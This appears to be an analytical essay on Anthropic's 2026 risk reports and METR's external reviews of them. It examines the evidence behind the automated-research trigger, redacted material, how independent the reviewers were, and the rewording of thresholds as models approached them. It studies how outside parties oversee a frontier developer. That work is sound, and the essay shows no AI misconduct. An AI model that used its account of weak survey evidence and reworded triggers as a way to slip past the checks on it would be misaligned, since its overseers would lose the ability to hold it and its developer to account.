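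### The February 2026 risk report

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from automated research, in AI and other fields, as "very low". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, agreed with the rating but found the evidence for it inadequate.

The clause then in force covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic argued mainly that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research. METR objected that AI could take over all the engineering, experiments and analysis and leave people to choose only the overall direction. Progress might then speed up enormously, so such a model could meet the clause without fully automating research. In its summary, Anthropic also called Opus 4.6 "far from" full automation, a stronger claim than in the argument METR reviewed, where it said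 only that the model was not "at (or very close to)" that point.

The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had done too well on most of Anthropic's automated tests for them to be informative. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. This was the standard from Anthropic's previous policy, which it replaced that month. The lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 45% had to give the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have supported a rating of "very low". METR suggested adding an option below 1% or letting people write in a percentage.

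Five of the 16 participants did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic followed up with those five, but not with the people who had given reassuring answers, and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never answered the question directly, so the correct count was 15 people below 50% and one missing answer. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it thought people might feel less free to give a worrying answer in conversation than in a survey. The survey's wording could also have discouraged worrying answers, because its title named the threshold and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic kept its finding even though almost a third of the sample gave an answer it needed to explain, so a reviewer should ask how many such answers would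 have changed the finding.

METR also wanted an argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology. It thought this was probably right, but Anthropic had given no evidence for it.

METR called none of these problems critical, meaning severe enough to make it reject the conclusion. This was largely because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months on the market. METR says that without this evidence, it would probably have requested much more information from Anthropic, and would have called some of the problems critical if the answers were not good enough.

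The finding also went out of date quickly. Anthropic stated in February that its report covered models it ran only internally, and that Opus 4.6 was its most capable model. But staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February. METR started its official review on 6 March and sent it to Anthropic on 27 April, when the company's researchers had had this much stronger model for two months. The review explicitly excludes Mythos Preview. Months of uneventful public use couldn't have provided reassurance about it either, because Anthropic had kept it from general release.

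### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) came out on the 14th and covered the period up to 15 July. Anthropic found that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace of progress.

The clause was a week old on 15 July. Its main conditions were a doubled pace of progress and a plausible link to automation. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been "a key factor" in keeping the faster trend going. That seems to satisfy the automation condition, so the finding depended largely on whether the pace had doubled.

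Anthropic's private estimate was a factor just below 2, very close to doubling. A factor of 1.2 would have produced the same public finding. According to Brinsa, METR thought the public report would have been more informative if it had said the factor was about two. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, though according to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The finding was therefore probably correct, but readers of the public version could not tell how close the factor was to 2.

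METR published its review on 5 November, 16 weeks after the end of the period the report covered. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic expects to publish a risk report every three to six months, and each one can leave out the month before publication, as Mowshowitz notes. The latest public evidence could therefore be seven months old when the next report appears.

More recent tests might not have settled the question. Anthropic was less confident than before because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as Axios quotes it. Outside testers had the same problem. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the model to be roughly on trend, based partly on a small amount of evidence that Anthropic had shared.

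The August report gave more information about unreleased models than February's did. It covered Model 2, which Anthropic used heavily for its own work and did not plan to sell. But Model 2 had not gone through Anthropic's full set of tests for a public release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Mowshowitz writes that when Anthropic reviews a model before internal use, most of the evidence comes from earlier versions of that model. This is a serious gap for a rate trigger, because a model can speed up research as soon as staff use it.

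### Redacted evidence

For its November assessment, METR read the private version of the August report. Anthropic also gave it figures on model training and the computing power used, benchmark scores for internal models, and forecasts for a future model, and let it interview staff. Much of this stayed private, including the forecasts and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of bottlenecks. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing but cannot assess it themselves.

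Anthropic's concern about speeding up other developers is serious, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the danger. It justifies withholding training methods and perhaps forecasts. It is a much weaker reason to leave the central estimate of acceleration out of the public report, because a competitor can't learn how to build anything from a figure just below 2.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to check the misalignment section of the August report for excessive redaction, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code. According to The Next Web, the review took 24 minutes. The model called the section largely faithful, but objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident it could have described abstractly. A developer's own model can't replace an outside reviewer, but an outsider with the same access could also criticise a redaction without revealing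 what was redacted.

### The November reversal

Anthropic changed its finding in November, in successive versions of its prospectus for investors, which Zinner compares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also wrote in that version that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, which is the wording Cotra quoted. In the 10 November version, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, so both accounts of the filing are accurate.

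A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two findings are compatible, because the system card's finding is about a single model and the later one is about the pace Anthropic expects. But a reviewer who read only the system card would have concluded that the trigger had not been met. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. A reviewer therefore has to check everything the company publishes, including what it tells investors.

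A finding that the trigger has been met needs checking too. The filing doesn't identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. Anthropic's forecasts were among the evidence METR could not publish, so outsiders cannot yet test the basis for the decision.

### How independent the reviewers are

Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied. In September, METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit METR's summary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

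| METR's review | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| February report, automated research | The report, private documents and answers to questions, METR's own tests | Could veto or redact; did neither |
| Mythos 5.1 | Information from Anthropic, a few tests by METR | Could edit; METR approved the final text |
| August report, misalignment | Internal version of the report | Could veto or redact; did neither |
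| August report, automated research | Private version of the report, internal data, interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose this |

A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because the public may not find out about blocked reviews. In the spring, Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed if the review was never published. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact reviews but not block them. Jurkovic and colleagues also expect their next reviews to have different terms.

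A reviewer whom management did not choose would be even more independent. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the company's directors, can request an external review of a risk report. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested one for the August report.

OpenAI has also used METR as an outside evaluator for self-improvement, but METR's review of GPT-5.6 Sol assessed only that model's abilities, and its November investigation of the pace of progress covered only Anthropic. To check OpenAI's rate clause, a reviewer would need to know how long each recent generation of models took to build, including unreleased ones, and how long comparable generations took in 2024.

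### Rewording a trigger as models approach it

Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Four of them changed or clarified a threshold shortly before or after an important finding.

| Date | Change | What happened around that time |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic dropped the standard of replacing an entry-level researcher | Two weeks earlier, it had said that this was becoming hard to rule out |
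| 2 April | It specified that capabilities, not productivity, must advance twice as fast | It announced Mythos Preview within days |
| 26 May | It revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | In August it reported that its models might give significant help but did not meet the new threshold |
| 8 July | It required progress to be double the earlier peak as well as the pace without AI | The August report covered the period up to a week later |

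With so many revisions, some were bound to fall close to an important finding, so the dates alone don't show that Anthropic was avoiding its triggers. A better check is to apply the old wording to the same evidence.

The July change in wording probably didn't affect the result. In METR's November estimates, Anthropic's pace was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with AI contributing a factor of about 1.7. Those figures fall short under both the April and July wordings. But if progress without AI had slowed to less than 95% of its earlier pace, 1.9 would have met the April wording but not the July one.

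The change to the weapons threshold probably did matter. The old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to develop such weapons, and the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic said in August that its models might give such people significant uplift. Anthropic would have struggled to say confidently that those models did not meet the old threshold.

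The abandoned entry-level standard might also have become relevant by August. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that substantial numbers of engineers thought AI might be able to replace junior employees within several months. Anthropic had good reasons to replace the standard, since it was hard to measure and a model can meet it without doubling the pace of progress. But the company could have kept it as an early warning that triggered a milder response.

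### Competitors and the company's own judgement

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to delay development only in certain competitive situations. An outside reviewer could hardly check these conditions, because even one who can see everything inside Anthropic would need information from its rivals about their models and safety arguments. Competitors keep their strongest models private, so Anthropic itself will rarely have clear evidence that none of them is close to the threshold.

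Anthropic's reason for these conditions is that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. In a part of the policy quoted by Zinner, it says of its stricter industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". This is a reasonable argument against an unconditional pause, but if every company makes its response depend on the others, all of them could meet their triggers without any having to slow down. The exception would be easier to check if a company using it had to name the competitor and give its evidence to an outside reviewer.

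The company also decides whether a threshold has been crossed. For Mythos Preview, that decision depended heavily on the judgement of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. METR thought Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, but under the current policy that view did not by itself require any response. Someone has to make the final decision, but the reviewer should be able to see who disagreed and why. The Next Web reports that senior people at Anthropic disagreed over whether to raise the misalignment rating in August, which readers learned from the review written by Claude.

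In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. He argues that replacing the previous version broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions, but he accepts that companies must be able to loosen their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. In his review of the August report, he also expects companies to use flexibility to be stricter, treating an obviously risky model as over the threshold even if it technically is not. Anthropic's November decision partly supports this expectation, since the company declared the threshold met before establishing that its current models met it.

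A company could keep the flexibility to change its triggers and still make it harder to avoid one by rewording it. For six months after any change, it could report its findings under both the old and new wording, and follow the stricter response if they differ. Anthropic would then have had to apply both the April and July wordings in its August report.
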